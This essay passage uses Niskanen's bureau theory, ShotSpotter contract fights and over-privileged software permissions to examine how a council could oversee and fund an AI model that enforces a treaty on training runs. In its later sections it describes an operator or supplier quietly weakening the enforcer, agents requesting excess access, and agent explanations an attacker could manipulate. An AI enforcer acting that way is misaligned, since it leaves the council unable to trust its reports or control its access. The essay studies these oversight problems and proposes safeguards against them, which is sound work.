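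In the fourth row, the bureau bargains each supplier down to its lowest price, which leaves suppliers with no surplus to lobby for. The council saves nothing, however, because the bureau spends the money on 33 more inspections. The council benefits from hard bargaining only if it also controls the size of the programme.

This surplus arises only if the bureau's expansion pushes up input prices. An order for 800 chips would hardly affect the world price, and a chip maker might lose from the treaty if the cap on training runs reduced its sales to developers. But if a firm makes tamper-resistant sensors solely for the treaty, has no rivals and earns 30 on the equipment for each inspection, it makes 3,000 from 100 inspections and 5,000 from 166.7. The council should therefore expect the most persistent promotion from firms whose products have few other buyers.

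### From an estimate to a signed request

Suppose the enforcer estimates that it needs 800 chips. The secretariat's engineers ask the supplier how many to order, and the supplier recommends a fifth more for busy periods, which makes 960. The secretariat's director expects the council to cut whatever she asks for, so she adds a quarter and signs a request for 1,200. A committee of the states most worried about illegal training runs endorses the request, and the full council votes yes or no.

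Each person can give a respectable reason for the extra 400 chips without lying. The supplier earns money on them. The director may gain little in salary, as the evidence on public pay suggests, but she would take the blame for a missed breach and pays nothing for spare capacity. Committee members can tell voters at home that they strengthened the treaty. The motives Niskanen described can therefore operate at every step after the estimate, and replacing the AI model would not remove the extra 400 chips from the request.

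The estimate itself may also depend on the supplier. If the enforcer relies on the manufacturer's figures for how much each sensor detects, it can calculate honestly and still arrive at the number of sensors the manufacturer hoped to sell. The operator might then present the request as the machine's neutral finding, which could make the council less likely to question it.

### Who fought for Chicago's gunshot sensors

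Gunshot detection shows how this can happen with an automated system that has no interests of its own. ShotSpotter, supplied by a company now called SoundThinking, uses microphones to pick up loud noises. An algorithm and human analysts decide whether each noise was gunfire, and the system alerts the police if so. In Chicago, the police operated the system, and the mayor and city council decided whether to pay for it.

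Chicago signed a three-year contract for ShotSpotter in August 2018. According to Fox News' *Chicago inspector general criticizes $33 million ShotSpotter system amid rise in shootings*, the police asked for an extension in November 2020 and the city granted it a month later. The Chicago Office of Inspector General published its audit in August 2021, eight months after the extension was granted, and concluded in *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021) that police responses to alerts rarely produced evidence of a gun-related crime. Officers found such evidence after 4,556 of the alerts, roughly one in ten. Some of the others may have been real gunfire that left no trace. The full report, *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), made no recommendations.

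Brandon Johnson won Chicago's mayoral election in April 2023 after promising to end the ShotSpotter contract, and the supplier's share price fell. In an email to employees that the newspaper South Side Weekly later obtained, chief executive Ralph Clark described a plan to "shore up" support among the police, council members and residents. Executives also met one of the mayor's advisers days before the council voted on the 2024 budget. Axios' *Chicago Mayor Brandon Johnson silent on ShotSpotter contract* (2024) reported that Clark told investors he was encouraged by the appointment of a new police superintendent, whom he called a "very strong local defender" of the technology.

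The superintendent did support the system, as did thirteen council members from wards that it covered. The council members wrote to him that it was critical to locating victims and pointed out that the 2024 budget already included the money, according to WBEZ (2024), the city's public radio station. After Johnson announced in February 2024 that he would not renew the contract, council members proposed an order to keep the sensors, which WBEZ reported the supplier had helped to draft. South Side Weekly found that the police provided a comparison of response times to strengthen the case, although the underlying data were inaccurate, according to a footnote.

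In September 2024, the council voted 33 to 14 to let the superintendent sign a new contract without the mayor, according to the Chicago Crusader's *Black Aldermen vote to help Chicago keep ShotSpotter*. The mayor still did not renew the contract, and the alerts stopped on 23 September (Type Investigations, 2024).

Niskanen was right about the supplier in this case, but his theory fits the public's role less well. He thought people who use a bureau's service would lose interest in preserving it, because the bureau takes all the benefit. In Chicago, the elected 8th District Council, a local body that deals with policing, demanded that the sensors stay and cited a petition with nearly 2,000 signatures. These residents may have valued the alerts more than the system cost, or wanted them partly because the whole city shared the bill. The supplier's campaign also aimed to win over residents, so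 the petition doesn't show what they would have wanted without the campaign. The police may simply have believed in the technology, and none of this evidence shows that they wanted a bigger budget for its own sake.

Coverage also grew without any public decision. In 2019, a billboard company asked the supplier to monitor several electronic billboards that it said people had shot at. The supplier installed sensors around them with police approval, and neither it nor the city acknowledged this publicly until journalists found out. A treaty enforcer's network could spread the same way if a state or company asked for extra monitoring and the operator agreed without telling the council.

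### When buyers cut back

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city manager and the acting police commissioner wanted to keep ShotSpotter, a gunfire-detection system, and the police listed 11 incidents in which it had detected gunfire that nobody reported by phone. Five councillors voted to end the contract, two voted against and two voted "present", according to Fox News' *Northeastern city votes to end ShotSpotter contract for gunfire-detection tech*. They had privacy concerns and doubted the system's reliability. The council, as sponsor, therefore reduced the programme against the wishes of the police, who operated it. Niskanen's first model allows this only if the sponsor is willing to go without the service.

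In Detroit, the police asked for roughly $2 million to continue the ShotSpotter gunshot detection system through March 2027. CBS News' *Detroit City Council delays decision on ShotSpotter contract extension* reported that council members delayed the decision so they could ask for more data, and that one was still trying to work out whether the system was worth the money. The council then renewed the contract by five votes to four, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026).

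Denver's police department decided to let its ShotSpotter contract expire at the end of 2026 and to remove sensors first from the areas with the fewest alerts. CBS News' *Denver's ShotSpotter gunshot detection system contract set to expire* (2026) reported that 25,217 alerts since 2020 had led to 655 arrests, or 2.6%, and that officers found shell casings after 26% of alerts. The department plans to invite bids for updated technology, so it may replace the system.

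These decisions show that a detection system's supplier, its operator and elected officials can all ask for money for it, and that sponsors sometimes refuse. The decisions all concern one company's product, in places where it was controversial enough to make the news. Most were about keeping a system rather than enlarging it, so they cannot show how often suppliers push for expansion.

### Access that nobody asked for

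People also give software far more access than it uses, often without anyone lobbying for it. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson and colleagues cite findings that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged and that accounts on cloud computing platforms used only 1% of their permissions. Both figures need some interpretation.

On GitHub, a site where programmers store code, a workflow is an automated routine that, for instance, tests the code whenever somebody changes it. GitHub gave workflows permission to change the code by default. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) reports that only about 900 of 447,238 workflows, or 0.2%, contained a line setting their own permissions. The rest kept the default. This shows how rarely people change a default, but not how many workflows had access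 they did not need.

It may also overstate the problem. The researchers focused on repositories where workflows updated the code or used GitHub's programming interface, so some of the workflows needed write access. In April 2021, GitHub also introduced a separate setting that let owners restrict permissions (GitHub, 2021), and a count of lines in workflow files would miss owners who used it.

Koishybayev and colleagues also compared GitHub with other platforms, a comparison much like the replacement test. On GitLab, a similar service, workflows for projects hosted there could not change the code unless a developer gave them a key. The same routine would therefore have had write access on GitHub but not on GitLab, because the platforms' designers made different choices.

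In February 2023, GitHub (2023) called its old default access for workflows "too permissive" and switched new accounts to read-only, but left existing accounts unchanged. Four months later, it reported that default settings still gave a significant number of workflows full write access they did not require. A council could easily make the same mistake with its enforcer. If the council granted it administrator credentials at every data centre for installation, the enforcer might still hold them ten years later unless somebody had the job of revoking them.

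The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), based on more than 500 risk assessments. Software accounts, which outnumbered human ones ten to one, used less than 5% of their permissions. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) reported overall use of 2%. Microsoft was selling a product to fix the problem, so it had a reason to choose alarming measures. More than 60% of the accounts in the 2023 report had used no permissions for 90 days, which lowers the average. A cloud platform also divides access into tens of thousands of permissions, and an account might rightly hold some that it needs only in an emergency.

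Microsoft's *CloudKnox Permissions Management CIEM White Paper* attributes the gap between permissions granted and used to missing procedures, not bad intent. Another cause is closer to the behavior of Niskanen's bureau. According to the security news site Dark Reading, services often request every permission they might ever need so that they don't have to ask again. The site cited the security company Permiso's finding that vendors of cloud security monitoring, whose work resembles an enforcer's, used 11% of the permissions their customers had granted. When approval is slow, even a supplier with modest aims has a reason to ask for too much at the start.

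### Sponsors who want more, and operators who ask for less

A council may want more enforcement than its enforcer recommends. In the earlier monitoring example, the best amount is 7.8 units. Suppose an illegal run causes a scandal and the council votes for 12 units to show that it has acted. The extra 4.2 units prevent only about 1.8 in expected damage, but council members can point to new cameras, while voters cannot see the money saved by not buying them. The council could make this choice even if every supplier stayed silent and the enforcer gave accurate advice. A council may also buy equipment when there is little evidence that it works. Phoenix, for example, renewed a $6 million contract for gunshot detection despite limited data showing that the technology works (Buchanan, 2026, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*).

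An enforcer without a career could be useful because it would lose nothing by reporting that it had no use for the money. But the operator speaks for it to the council, and an operator that stood to gain from the larger budget might leave that report out.

An operator can also ask for too little. A private operator on a fixed fee would keep whatever it did not spend. Niskanen's proposal to cut senior officials' pay as budgets rose could have a similar effect if nobody measured the output well.

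If such an operator ran the enforcer on 600 chips instead of 800, its detection rate would fall by 7.8 percentage points. Assuming one attempted run a year, the enforcer would miss about one more run every thirteen years, and the council might never find out. Tests with planted breaches would reveal the difference only if they used many breaches. With 20 planted breaches, the enforcer would still find at least 18 about 28% of the time on 600 chips, compared with 68% on 800.

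The firm that supplies the model might also prefer a weak enforcer if it trains large models itself and the enforcer monitors its data centres.

Suppliers can press for more spending while providing too little service. ShotSpotter's contract in Chicago required it to detect at least 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covered, but a police analysis found that it had detected about 80% of shootings over 20 months. In internal emails after the system missed a shooting in 2022, the supplier's executives blamed broken sensors, did not know when they could repair them, and wrote that they could not admit this to the city, South Side Weekly reported. A supplier can profit both by selling more coverage and by spending less on maintaining it, so a council that only looked for inflated requests would miss poor maintenance.

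### Safeguards for the people around the enforcer

The council could start by keeping suppliers out of the request. Suppliers would still have to explain what their equipment can do, but they should not calculate how much of it the enforcer needs, draft the council's resolutions, or measure their own performance. In Chicago, the supplier's analysts helped decide which noises counted as gunfire, so the supplier produced some of the data about its own service. To keep suppliers out, the secretariat would need engineers who understood the equipment well enough to challenge them. The separation would still be incomplete if those engineers hoped to work for the supplier later.

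Publishing each version of a request would expose padding that separation did not prevent. The council would see the enforcer's estimate of 800 chips, the supplier's recommendation of 960 and the secretariat's request for 1,200, with a name and a reason beside each increase. Parkinson and colleagues propose that when an agent asks for more access, its owner should see an explanation built from trusted records rather than from the agent's account, which an attacker could manipulate. A council could apply the same rule to its human operator and take workload and past use directly from the logs. It would have to keep some details secret, such as sensor locations, which would help violators avoid detection, but it could publish the totals and the reasons for changing them.

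An independent estimate of need is most useful before the council commits. Chicago's audit reached the public after the extension, when the police and many council members already relied on the system. The City of Minneapolis' *Landscape of Municipal Analysis on Gunshot Detection Systems* lists other approaches, including a pilot programme with an academic study in Durham County, North Carolina, and an audit by New York's comptroller. For the treaty, a body with a fixed budget could estimate each year how many chips and sensors are needed, without seeing the secretariat's figure, and then compare the two figures. It should also check whether the operator is asking for too little. But if it used the supplier's assumptions, it would reproduce the supplier's bias.

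Competing suppliers can provide another estimate. South Side Weekly reported that when Chicago asked for information about gunshot detection, Flock responded and its rival SoundThinking indicated that it would too. Rival bids may reduce the price, but every bidder wants the city to buy something, so none is a good judge of whether the city needs a system at all.

The council must also be able to end a service it has bought. South Side Weekly reported that in some cities that cancelled ShotSpotter, the supplier quietly kept its sensors running and gave information to the police. Cambridge's council set a 90-day limit for ending use of the system and required the devices to be removed. A treaty council would need a similar deadline and an outside inspector to confirm that the sensors are gone and the enforcer's credentials no longer work.
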